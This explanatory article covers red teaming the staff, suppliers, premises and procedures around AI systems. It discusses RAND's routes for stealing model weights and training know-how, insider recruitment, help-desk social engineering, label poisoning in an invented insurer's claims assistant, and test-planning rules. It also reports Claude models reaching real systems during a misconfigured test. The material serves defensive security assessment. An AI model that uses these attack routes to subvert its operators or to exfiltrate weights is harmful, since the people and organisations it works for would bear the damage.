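# Red teaming the people and processes around AI: social engineering, physical access and procedural weaknesses

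## What does it mean to red team the people and processes around an AI system?

Red teaming the people and processes around an AI system means testing, with the owner's permission, whether an adversary could subvert the system through the staff, suppliers, premises and routines it depends on. This matters because a model can pass all of its developer's tests while its deployment remains easy to subvert. Model tests examine how a model responds to inputs, but an attacker can also ring the help desk for a new password, bribe a contractor, follow an employee through a door, or persuade someone to change the model's instructions. None of these requires the model to make a mistake. A well-behaved model may even be more useful to the attacker than a faulty one, because it follows whatever instructions appear to come from its operator.

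Security practitioners have tested people and premises for decades, but AI testers have mostly tested models. Few AI companies have published results from tests of their staff or procedures. Much of the evidence therefore comes from incidents and other industries.

### Terms

A red team is a group authorised to act as an adversary to find out how an organisation or system fails. The *red team* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary adds the purpose of demonstrating what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. The target can be wider than technology, because NIST's *red team exercise* entry describes a simulated attack on an organisation's missions or business processes. These would include the way a bank approves loans or an AI company approves changes to a model.

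A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined set of systems or premises, and it is usually narrower than a red team exercise. Most of the seven definitions in NIST's *penetration testing* entry concern the security of a system or application, though one also covers processes. In practice, penetration testers test the targets on the client's list, while a red team starts from something an attacker would want, such as a false payment or a copy of a model, and looks for any permitted way to get it.

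Model red teaming tests an AI model by trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden output or actions. Many writers call it AI red teaming, which causes some of the confusion in the field. NIST defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system, often in a controlled environment and together with the developers. This definition repeats the wording of President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which has since been rescinded. The definition mentions neither an adversary nor the organisation that runs the system.

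Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring someone into giving access, information or help. Some definitions in NIST's *social engineering* entry cover only obtaining information, such as a password, while others include unauthorised access and fraud. The wider definitions suit AI deployments better because an employee with no password worth stealing may still be able to approve a payment or edit a document that a model relies on.

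An insider is someone who already has legitimate access, but policies differ on whom they include. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), counts anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, including contractors, vendors, repair staff and former employees. Insider threats need not be malicious, and CISA also lists negligence, such as letting a stranger follow through a secure entrance, and accidents, such as opening an infected attachment in a fraudulent email. The last example is also social engineering, so one event can fall into both categories. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the agency has since added guidance on hybrid and remote work, visitor screening and the use of AI to manipulate or deceive.

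### From war games to prompts

Accounts of the term's origin differ slightly. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) credits the US military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. During the Cold War that enemy was the Soviet Union, hence the colour red. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) goes back further, to Kriegsspiel, a Prussian tabletop war game that it dates to 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussia and red pieces for its opponent. It also places the American practice in the Cold War, when the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, ran simulations for the US government.

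Red teaming came to mean questioning one's own side's thinking as well as imitating an enemy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, as Majumdar and colleagues recount, the Pentagon set up red team units to prevent similar intelligence failures, and an Army school at Fort Leavenworth taught officers to challenge the assumptions in their own side's plans. NDU Press' *Red Team*, a review of Micah Zenko's book of that title, quotes a definition that covers both meanings, including simulations, probes for vulnerabilities and "alternative analysis". The two meanings still conflict in debates about AI.

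Computer security adopted the idea through the military. *US Government Computer Penetration Programs and the Implications for Cyberwar* (Hunt, 2012) identifies the US Department of Defense as the driving force behind computer penetration methods, which analysts developed while studying time-sharing computers, machines that many people used at once. An early example that survives in full is the evaluation of Multics, an operating system for such machines, by two Air Force officers between March 1972 and June 1973. *Multics Security Evaluation* (Karger and Schell, 1974) describes the system's hardware, software and procedural controls, the last of which included a record of logins and the routines for maintaining the software. Majumdar and colleagues credit the National Security Agency with pioneering red teams in the 1980s, but the Multics work suggests that attention to procedures is at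 least a decade older. They also describe a shift in the 2000s from isolated penetration tests to assessments that also covered buildings and the deception of staff.

Most of this was lost when the term was applied to AI. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes tasks such as coaxing a model into giving a wrong answer to a sum or revealing a fake credit card number. CSET observed that some experts found this closer to stress testing software than to traditional red teaming, where the aim is to break in as a real attacker would.

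The narrow usage has persisted. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) reports that most exercises examine individual models in isolation from the systems around them. It draws on a December 2024 workshop with participants from universities, government and companies. *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teaming inside organisations, finds the same emphasis in research on methods. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) cites a comparison of the AI and cybersecurity literatures, which similarly found that most efforts consist of prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions, with little analysis of who would attack and why.

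There are exceptions. CSET noted in its earlier piece that Google's red team also practised copying a model, and that NVIDIA's approach included tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through their response to an invented incident. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's testers, presents imitating real attacks on end-to-end systems as the core of red teaming. The narrowing is therefore a tendency in usage and published research, and large companies may do more than they publish. But even an end-to-end test of a product can leave out the help desk that guards its administrators' accounts.

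More recently, the spread of agents, models that act through software tools, has led some writers back towards the older scope. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes testing for harmful text from testing for harmful action. An agent that answers politely while leaking data through a tool would pass only the first kind of test. The last of the book's five testing phases covers the controls themselves, including whether an attacker could deceive the person who approves the agent's actions. In *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, Janssen (2026) calls the testing of oversight structures, controls and accountability "governance red teaming" and assigns it to a risk or board committee rather than to technical staff. Janssen proposes this as a design and has no results from using it.

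### Two arguments for a wider scope

Majumdar and colleagues make the fullest case against testing models alone. They argue that red teaming began as a critical thinking exercise that asks what an organisation did, or failed to do, that could lead to failure in real conditions. Testing a finished product comes too late to ask most of that, so they propose work at two levels. At the micro level, testers examine the model for the limits of its capabilities, unusual cases that expose unexpected behaviour, and risks that would otherwise appear only after release.

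The macro level covers the system's whole life, in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At the design stage, it asks whether the planned human oversight is practical, and at the data stage, who can access and alter the training data. During development, it examines outside software libraries and how code and model files are protected against unauthorised changes. During deployment and maintenance, it examines how updates reach users and whether staff have seen so many false alarms that they would ignore a real one. A retired system can still leave sensitive data in backups. Findings at each level should redirect work at the other, so that a weakness in the model prompts a fresh look at operating procedures, and vice versa.

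*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar complaint with a different argument. It holds that the defining feature of red teaming is the imitation of adversaries, who take the easiest way in, whether the weakness lies in the AI or in the ordinary software around it. A team that tests only one part is therefore not imitating a real adversary. The paper concludes that AI red teaming is a specialised form of cyber red teaming and should adopt its habits: an explicit account of who the attacker is and what resources they have, agreed procedures for disclosing flaws, and rules of engagement, which set out in writing what testers may do, to whom and when, and who can stop them.

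Sinha and colleagues support the claim with a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported planning before an engagement, scanning systems, analysing vulnerabilities or exploiting ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages of an exercise better, but none described an attack on an AI component. The comparison covers only published work, which may not match what companies do in private, and researchers can publish an attack on a model far more easily than an account of how they deceived a client's receptionist.

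Both papers argue that testing a model is not the same as testing the system around it, and that AI testers should learn from cybersecurity. They disagree about the purpose of red teaming. Majumdar and colleagues object to treating it as a strictly adversarial contest to find clever exploits, and want managers, lawyers and ethicists involved from the start. Sinha and colleagues want it to simulate a realistic attacker within a defined engagement. For example, a review at inception might reveal that nobody has decided who may change a model's instructions, while a simulated attack would show whether an outsider can get them changed.

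Majumdar and colleagues concede that cyber practices may not transfer to AI, because AI systems behave probabilistically and sit in complicated social settings. Sinha and colleagues are more confident. They reject the related view that AI differs in kind from software and needs its own disclosure centres and reward schemes for people who report flaws, pointing out that cyber red teaming has already absorbed the internet, cloud services and connected devices. The doubt about transfer applies less to people and procedures than to models. An AI company's help desk resets passwords much as a bank's does, so a test that works at one should work at the other. Transferring cyber practices is harder for the people who check a model's decisions, because their job barely existed a few years ago.

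Both works are position papers, and neither measures whether a wider exercise finds more than a narrow one. Practitioners' opinions also favor a wider exercise. In an interview for *How Should Effective AI Red Teams Operate?* (Alger, 2026), Peter Garraghan, a professor at Lancaster University, said that the model is rarely the sole point of failure. Garraghan also runs Mindgard, which tests AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in broad tests.

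### An example: the insurer's claims assistant

An insurer might have an AI assistant for claims that reads customers' emails, consults an internal library, pays claims under 1,000 euros by itself and passes larger ones to staff. At least six groups can change what the assistant does, and each can fail in a way that a test of the model would miss.

- The keeper of the system prompt, the standing instructions that the assistant receives before any customer writes to it. During a backlog a manager asks for a looser rule on receipts, and the keeper edits the live prompt without a second person's approval. The assistant follows the new rule correctly, but every test of it predates the change.
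- The library editors, who maintain the policy terms and payment rules. Someone posing as a colleague sends in a revised rule, and an editor publishes it without checking where it came from. The assistant applies it, as it should.
- The help desk, which resets staff passwords. A caller pretends to be the keeper of the system prompt and obtains a reset. The caller now has the keeper's powers and has not sent the model a single message.
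- The labelling contractors, who mark past claims as genuine or fraudulent so that the insurer can train and score the assistant. One of them takes money from a repair shop to mark its inflated invoices as genuine. If the insurer scores the assistant against the same labels, the corrupted assistant gets a good mark.
- The claims reviewers, who decide the larger claims. Short of time, they approve whatever the assistant recommends without opening the file. A model test would record a success at the moment the assistant handed the claim over.
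- The model supplier, which runs the underlying model. It installs a newer version and tells nobody at the insurer who would know to test again. The insurer's results now describe a model that it no longer uses.

Under CISA's definition, the contractors and the supplier's engineers are insiders, as are the insurer's own employees. Only the library and help-desk failures require an outsider to deceive someone. The contractor acts for money, and the other three lapses involve no attacker until somebody notices the gap and uses it. The list is short because the insurer's main worry is false payments. Developers who must protect the model itself from theft face many more routes of attack, which RAND has catalogued.

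What testers find depends on what the insurer asks them to do. Penetration testers might try to get past the login of the claims portal. Model red teamers would write emails intended to make the assistant pay a false claim. A red team asked to test the whole process would also aim to get a false claim paid, but could try the help desk, the library and the reviewers' routine as well as the emails. If the emails all fail, the insurer has learned something about only one route, and even that route may not be safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks does not show that the risks are low, particularly when testers have little access or few resources.

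Some failures belong to no single group. Sinha and colleagues point out that individually safe components can form an unsafe system. Suppose the assistant, as intended, never pays 1,000 euros or more, and the claims software lets a customer open several claims for one loss, which is convenient after a storm. A customer who divides a loss of 3,600 euros into four claims of 900 gets the whole sum without any employee seeing it. Good controls can also make a secure system out of insecure parts. If the insurer holds every payment to a new bank account until a second employee approves it, an email that fools the assistant may not get the sender any money. That protection depends on whether the second employee actually checks the payment, which no test of the model can establish.

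## Which people, places and routines can an attacker use?

Two RAND studies give the most detailed public accounts of how a thief might steal from a developer of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 routes to a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 routes to the know-how behind frontier models. Both studies sort the routes into nine categories. Five are mostly digital, though they include social engineering to obtain passwords. The other four cover recruiting or manipulating people, eavesdropping and similar access to data, entering premises, and suppliers.

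The later study counts 38 of its 44 routes as taken from the earlier one, but the two lists do not match item by item. For example, the later list omits password guessing and adds seduction and the removal of devices from the premises. The totals depend partly on how finely each team divided the subject, so the increase from 38 to 44 does not show that the danger has grown.

Both studies concern theft and largely leave out attacks that change what a model does, such as editing the system prompt or bribing the labeller in the insurer's case. Many ways in work for both kinds of attack, since a caller who obtains a password reset can use it to copy a file or alter one. A red team testing a deployed assistant can therefore use RAND's list of ways in, but it needs its own list of what an attacker might do once inside.

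### Why know-how leaks more easily than weights

An algorithmic insight is a new technique or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system, for instance by making it cheaper to train. A company's private recipe for training a model is one example. The transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, was another before it was published. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues exclude weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public from the definition.

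The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes of storage. A company can keep them on a few guarded servers and let staff use the model but not copy the weights. Their size also slows a thief down, because sending a single terabyte through a connection limited to one megabyte per second would take more than eleven days. RAND includes such limits in its stricter security levels. Some of its experts thought them extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

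An insight may fit into a few sentences. Workshop participants in the later study said that an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A glimpse of a whiteboard or a few lines of code on a screen might also be enough. Insights are also harder to gather in one place, because they exist in documents, chat messages, slides and people's memories. Some are large, such as a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to defend.

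Stolen weights and stolen training recipes are also useful to a thief in different ways. Someone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model immediately. Using a recipe takes data, engineers and far more computing power, but the thief can apply it to one model after another or sell it to a better-equipped buyer. The theft of a recipe is also harder to detect, because someone can reveal it over dinner without leaving a record, while the transfer of a file as large as the weights should show up in the network logs.

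### People, premises and suppliers

Most of RAND's examples are incidents from outside AI companies. They show that a method has worked somewhere, which is weaker evidence than a test on AI staff would be.

Bribery is the simplest way to recruit an employee. In 2023 US authorities arrested two Navy sailors for passing military information to China in exchange for money. Recruiters can also use extortion. Russia has been accused of forcing Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. A less brutal recruiter may ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and later threaten to expose it. RAND points out that recruiters need not reveal whom they work for. They can invent a cause that suits the target, for example by posing as campaigners for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive. Even a loyal employee may therefore help an attacker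 without realising who benefits.

An adversary can also train someone for a type of role, sometimes long before choosing a target, and help them get hired. RAND's examples include Marcus Klingberg, the deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, who passed information to the Soviet Union. Former employees are a risk even if nobody recruits them, since they take their knowledge with them and may not recognise it as secret. In a 2025 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that an employee of a major technology company uploaded proprietary AI information and then left to start a business. If so, closing the employee's access on the last day would not have prevented the upload.

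Elicitation means drawing out information through seemingly innocent conversation. For example, a stranger at a conference might ask how a team solved a training problem, and a researcher might answer as they would a colleague. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the open culture of AI research makes elicitation particularly promising for attackers, but they cite no cases, so their assessment rests on expert judgement.

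An attacker can steal information by shoulder surfing, which means reading a screen or document over someone's shoulder. In an authorised test in 2016, security testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and captured sensitive information by sight in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them in under 15 minutes. The result is a decade old and comes from companies in general, but an AI laboratory's screens are no harder to read. An attacker can also use a hidden microphone to gather information without being in the room. An OpenAI engineer has pleaded not guilty to planting a recorder in an executive conference room. People may also carry equipment out of the building. One US Navy contractor went to prison for stealing and reselling almost 600,000 dollars' worth of equipment, including hard drives. The motive was apparently profit rather than espionage, but a buyer could still have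 read any data left on the drives.

Attackers can also get in through a company's suppliers. The attackers who took tens of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management entered with a password stolen from a subcontractor. An AI company depends on cloud providers, chat and code-hosting services, consultants with access to its systems, and other people's software. In December 2022 someone replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models, with a malicious package that extracted data from the machines that installed it. The company's own AI tools can also leak secrets. A coding assistant that can read all of the company's code may suggest a secret technique to an employee who doesn't have permission to see it.

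### Which attackers could use these routes?

RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the people, time, money and infrastructure behind a single operation. Each grade includes the abilities of the grades below it.

| Grade | People and time | Budget in US dollars | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to 1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
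| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to 10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; also insiders | Up to 1 million | Crime groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, one year | Up to 10 million | Leading state-backed groups, many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with methods years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to 1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

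RAND puts insiders in the third grade alongside crime groups because defending against either takes a comparable investment, even though a disgruntled researcher may have no budget at all. A company that builds its defences for the second grade has therefore not planned for its own employees. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks in the third grade.

The later study's main finding is that its experts judged several routes feasible even for attackers at OC1, the bottom of the scale: exposed passwords and other credentials, misconfigured systems, former employees, social engineering and compromised software from suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this chiefly to failures in the defender's people and processes, since none of these routes demands much technical skill. Participants also ranked the recruitment and manipulation of people as their highest-priority threat.

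Incidents give the finding some support. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, because an access token gave permission to more files than intended. Anyone who found the link could have accessed the data. RAND also cites a collection of more than 20,000 US data breaches, over 11 per cent of which involved the organisation disclosing information by mistake. These cases show that such errors are common, but not how often an amateur with 1,000 dollars could use one to steal a model or an important insight.

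### What the ratings can support

The experts' ratings come from worksheets, a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and follow-up interviews. Twenty people took part: ten attended in person and ten submitted their answers separately. Three had expertise in human intelligence (the recruitment and manipulation of people) and one in supply-chain attacks. Nobody attacked a company as part of the study, so it did not measure success rates.

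According to the study's description of its method, the experts answered yes or no to whether each route was feasible for each grade of attacker, and the researchers converted the combined answers to a five-point scale. Elsewhere, the study describes ratings from one to five. It does not give the conversion formula, and the appendix it cites for the full scores contains no scores. Readers can therefore see which routes the experts considered easy, but not how far apart the routes scored or how closely the experts agreed.

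The share of experts who call an attack feasible is also different from its chance of success. Suppose all 20 experts think an amateur would succeed once in 20 attempts, and all call that feasible. If the scale follows the share of yes votes, this route receives the highest score. A route that 12 experts think is nearly certain to succeed and eight think is impossible scores lower, even though the group's average estimate of success is about 60 per cent.

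Each score in the 2024 study roughly represents the likelihood that one operation could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic defences. The attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several obstacles remain, so a high score for social engineering does not mean the thief is likely to obtain the weights. The risk can also be serious at a modest score if many people try. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64 per cent chance of at least one success.

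That study drew on interviews with 32 experts, most of whom commented on only a minority of the routes. They largely agreed about digital attacks and about what weaker attackers could do. Their opinions varied widely on human intelligence, physical entry and suppliers, the areas with the least public research. They did agree that insiders were a major source of risk. The finding about amateurs is therefore better supported than any ranking of what state agencies can do inside a building.

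Expert judgement still has an advantage over published cases because it can draw on attacks that never became public. Many of the national security specialists RAND interviewed said this was true of most of the advanced state attacks they knew of, though outsiders cannot check such claims. The experts' ratings also go out of date. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published theirs in July 2026, 14 months after the workshop, and the scale measures attackers in people and dollars even though AI keeps changing what a small team can do. RAND suggested in 2024 that targeted phishing would be among the first kinds of attack to benefit from AI.

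The ratings are good enough for deciding what to test first. A red team with two weeks could reasonably begin with forgotten accounts, departed staff and the help desk, and leave exotic eavesdropping equipment for later. The ratings are not evidence that a particular help desk would fail, that one company is safer than another, or that a given control would halve the risk.

### What an assessor can check

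RAND pairs each grade of attacker with a security level (SL) intended to stop it, from SL1 to SL5. The 2026 study adds a parallel set of insight security levels (ISL), whose measures build on those for protecting model weights. Both studies present the levels as rough benchmarks and warn against treating them as a compliance regime. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024. A separate standard has since grown out of that level.

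Many of the measures are concrete enough to test. ISL2 calls for a formal departure process in which the company promptly closes people's accounts, withdraws their building access, recovers their devices, and confirms that they have returned or deleted its data. An assessor could check whether anyone who left in the past six months still has a working account or badge. ISL3 includes a clean-desk rule for sensitive areas, which an assessor could check by walking through them in the evening and noting any papers, notebooks and whiteboards left in view. It also calls for random spot checks on how staff handle devices and sensitive material. The assessor would ask for the results and see whether recurring problems led to changes in training or policy.

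ISL3 requires a company to divide its insights into compartments, each with a list of approved people. The assessor can compare each list with the people who can actually log in to the computers and open the doors. ISL4 adds two-person authorisation for the most sensitive insights, which the assessor can test by asking an authorised employee to try to open one alone. It also requires people in powerful roles to take holidays, because a replacement may notice irregularities that the usual person has hidden. This check fails if nobody takes over their work during the holiday.

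The security levels (SLs) for model weights include adversarial tests. SL2 introduces drills that identify staff who ignore the rules, and SL3 adds penetration tests of buildings and red teaming that simulates insiders. At SL4, the company occasionally tests employees' integrity and has testers try to smuggle out the weights.

The stricter levels change daily work considerably. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented researcher, Dr Chen, who chooses training data and wants to know how it affects another team's secret recipe. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL2, she asks her manager, and the other team's leader sends a summary. At ISL3, an approved researcher writes a version without the secret details and sends it through a monitored channel. At ISL4, two people must approve the transfer,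 and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At ISL5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers prepare her answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it between buildings on a storage device under a two-person rule.

Other restrictions intrude more on employees' lives. ISL3 bans personal devices for AI research. ISL4 removes Wi-Fi from secure facilities, limits remote work to approved locations, and requires some staff to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. ISL5 bans remote work on protected insights and may require people to live on site.

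The experts disagreed about whether such measures are worth their cost, though they generally agreed that security is both necessary and expensive. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted the value of soundproof rooms and shielded facilities, but most former intelligence staff considered them essential against states. A company can protect different assets at different levels. It might protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second if it thinks thieves are more likely to want the weights.

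## How is an assessment planned, authorised and carried out?

A company that knows which assets it wants to protect can start planning an assessment by listing the events it must prevent, such as the payment of a false claim or the theft of a model's weights. Three published procedures describe the steps from that list to a finished test.

NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (SP 800-115, 2008) divides an assessment into planning, execution and follow-up. Control CA-8 in SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, requires penetration tests at intervals that the organisation sets. Three enhancements to CA-8 add an independent team, red team exercises (which may include social engineering), and announced or unannounced attempts to get past a building's physical controls.

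The European Central Bank's framework for threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming, TIBER-EU, is more detailed. The bank published it in 2018 and revised it in 2025 to match the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on the financial sector's computer systems. DORA requires the banks, insurers and other financial firms that authorities select to undergo a threat-led penetration test, normally at least every three years. The test takes place on the live systems that support the firm's critical or important functions. None of these procedures is specific to AI, but their stages suit an AI deployment because most concern people and permissions.

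### Choosing the goal, the attacker and the scenarios

The goal should describe a harm, such as a false payment, rather than a system, such as the insurer's claims portal, so that the testers look at every route to that harm.

The next step is to work out who would want to cause the harm and what they could do. Under TIBER-EU, a specialist provider studies the groups likely to attack the firm and what they could learn about it from public sources, such as the names of its staff and suppliers. DORA requires this provider to be external even when the firm uses its own testers. A small company can start with a rougher analysis based on RAND's attacker levels.

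The firm then chooses at least three scenarios. DORA's detailed rules allow one of them to describe an attack that nobody has yet seen, which is useful for AI systems because few incidents are public. A scenario sets out where the attacker starts, what they want, which routes they may try and where the testers must stop. The starting point greatly affects the cost. If testers want to know what a dishonest contractor could do, the firm can give them a contractor's account so that they don't have to spend weeks getting hired.

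### Rules of engagement and the control group

NIST's template for rules of engagement in SP 800-115 covers the scope, schedule, locations, equipment and contacts. It also covers the criteria for halting the test and the plan for responding if the testers cause damage or a real attacker appears during the test. It ends with a page for signatures.

TIBER-EU forbids actions such as destroying equipment, making uncontrolled changes to data, endangering critical services, blackmail, and threatening or bribing employees. The bans on blackmail, threats and bribery rule out a direct test of the recruitment and manipulation of people, the threat that RAND's workshop participants ranked highest. Testers can instead ask a willing employee to play someone who has already been recruited, and see how far that person gets before anyone notices.

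A small control group knows about the test, but the defenders do not. The group approves risky steps and can stop the test. It might consist of a senior manager, the person who runs the service, a lawyer and someone in security who can tell whether an alarm comes from the test. Each extra member makes a leak more likely, but relying on one person is dangerous because they may be asleep when a guard calls the police. SP 800-115 suggests that a trusted third party can check whether suspicious activity is part of the test before the defenders respond to it as an attack.

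Someone also has to check that the agreed limits are actually in place. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access. According to the company's statement in Capacity's *How Anthropic AI was able to hack three companies*, a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner had left the internet available. SiliconANGLE reports that at one point the model identified an application as outside the test and stopped attacking it. These tests were of models rather than staff, but the cause was procedural, and checking the connection beforehand could have revealed it.

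### Running the test and stopping it

DORA's rules require the active phase, in which the testers attack, to last at least 12 weeks, not counting preparation, intelligence work and reporting. A patient attacker can wait for a holiday or a change of staff, but testers who have only a few days must work quickly and in ways that are easier to detect, which makes the defenders look better than they are.

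SP 800-115 describes the attack as a loop in which testers gain some access, then return to the discovery phase to look for further systems and weaknesses they can now reach. If they get stuck, TIBER-EU lets the control group give them a "leg-up", such as a working account, so that one strong control does not leave everything behind it untested. The report must record where this happened, because an attack that needed a leg-up to get past the help desk shows a weakness further inside, but not that an outsider could have reached it.

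When defenders notice the testers, the control group has to pause the test, reveal it, or let the defenders respond. Under DORA's rules, a discovered test can sometimes continue, with the authority's agreement, as an open exercise in which testers and defenders work together. Time spent this way still counts towards the 12 weeks.

To stop a test safely, the testers must end the attack, return badges, remove any devices and accounts they have added, undo their changes and delete the data they copied. Otherwise they may leave attackers a new way in.

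### Reporting, repairing and testing again

Under DORA's rules, the testers deliver their report within four weeks of the end of the active phase, and the defenders deliver theirs within ten weeks. The two groups also replay the attack together, which reveals alarms that went off but that nobody understood. The firm then writes a repair plan, and the authority issues a document confirming that the test followed the rules. A firm can receive this document even if the attackers reached every goal.

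A useful finding describes a routine rather than a person, so that the company can see what to change. An example is "The help desk resets a password for any caller who knows an employee number." The company might fix this by requiring the help desk to ring back on the number in the staff directory. A retest a few months later would show whether staff still follow the rule when they are busy. It should use a different caller and story, since staff who recognise the old story may still believe a new one.

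### A test plan for the insurer's claims assistant

The insurer in the earlier example could fit its plan on one page. Suppose that it hires an outside team for six weeks.

- Objectives: find out whether an outsider, or one insider acting alone, can get a false claim paid or change the assistant's instructions.
- Scenario 1, the help desk: using only public information, testers ask for a reset of the password of the system prompt's keeper, in up to five calls on different days. With the keeper's account, they submit a change to a copy of the assistant that has the normal approval process but no customers. If every call fails, the control group gives them the account.
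- Scenario 2, the library: a tester posing as a colleague sends the editors a payment rule for an invented policy that no customer holds. If an editor publishes it, an invented customer claims 900 euros under that policy, payable to an account that the insurer controls.
- Scenario 3, the labelling contractors: one contractor, who has agreed to take part, gives the wrong label to 20 invented claims. Over four weeks the testers count how many of the errors the insurer's checks catch. The insurer keeps these claims out of the assistant's training data.
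- Forbidden actions: bribes and threats; lures about pay, illness or family; approaches to staff outside work or through personal accounts; changes to the live system prompt; use of real customers' claims; attacks on a supplier's systems without the supplier's written consent.
- Evidence to collect: a log of every step with its time; each request, the check that staff made and the result; who approved each change, by role; whether anybody reported the approach, and how quickly.
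- Stop conditions: testers reach real customers' data or money; the assistant starts treating real customers differently; an employee becomes distressed; someone calls the police; signs of a genuine attack appear; neither of the two control group contacts answers the phone.

Using an invented policy in the second scenario limits the damage but doesn't eliminate it, because a language model might apply the new rule to real policies. The testers should therefore add the rule to the copy's library first and check its effects.

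The small number of tests limits what the insurer can conclude. If a caller would succeed three times in ten, five independent calls would all fail about 17 per cent of the time. Five refusals are encouraging, but they don't prove that the help desk is safe. A bad result in the labelling scenario would support a firmer conclusion. If the checks catch none of the 20 errors, the insurer can say with 95 per cent confidence that they catch fewer than about 14 per cent of such errors, provided that the invented claims resemble real ones and each has the same chance of being caught.

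The plan leaves out the customer who splits one loss into several small claims, because an engineer can check that by entering the claims in a test version of the software, without deceiving anyone.

### Why a signature may not be enough

In September 2019 Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, who worked for the security company Coalfire, entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, at night. Iowa's state court administration had hired Coalfire to test its security, including the security of several buildings. The two set off an alarm and waited for the police. They showed the deputies a letter of authorisation, and the deputies telephoned court officials, who confirmed the test. The county sheriff then arrived and had both testers arrested, on the grounds that the state had no authority to permit a break-in at a county building.

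The testers, DeMercurio and Wynn, spent the night in jail on charges of burglary and possession of burglary tools. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in January 2020. The testers sued, and in January 2026, shortly before the trial, Dallas County agreed to pay them $600,000.

The settlement came more than six years after the arrest, so it offers little reassurance to testers planning a job, and it did not resolve who should have authorised the entry. The state court administration said after the arrests that it had not expected a forced entry, although the contract documents allowed for physical attacks, including lock-picking. So the client and the testers understood the contract differently, and the county, which controlled the building, had not agreed to it. A letter from the client can show that testers are honest, but it does not authorise entry if the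 client has no right to permit it.

When a test involves something an AI company doesn't control, the company needs written agreement from whoever does. A landlord may run the lobby, an outside firm may answer the help desk's phones, and a cloud provider may store the model weights. Anyone who might call the police also needs a phone number that someone will answer at night.

Government policy gives testers only partial protection. CyberScoop reports that the US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge people under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people for reporting flaws, has since proposed similar protection for research on AI systems. The federal policy would not have helped in Adel, because the burglary charges were brought under state law.

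### The Cathedral case

In October 2026 a dispute over permission arose at Anthropic. Cathedral, a security start-up founded months earlier by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), ran AI agents against the company's systems. Cathedral says the agents found a way in within 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) describes the exercise as a test under Anthropic's authorised programme for reporting vulnerabilities.

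The agents exploited weaknesses in third-party software that Anthropic used for administration and sales, and did not attack Claude. According to Cathedral's draft report, which the Washington Post reviewed, the agents gained access to meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but disputes much of Cathedral's interpretation of it. The company says the agents reached only a limited part of its sales, personnel and IT systems, and did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the code of its AI systems or the model weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese report on the Post's findings and the most detailed account, adds that the systems the agents reached held some business contact details and basic records of user accounts.

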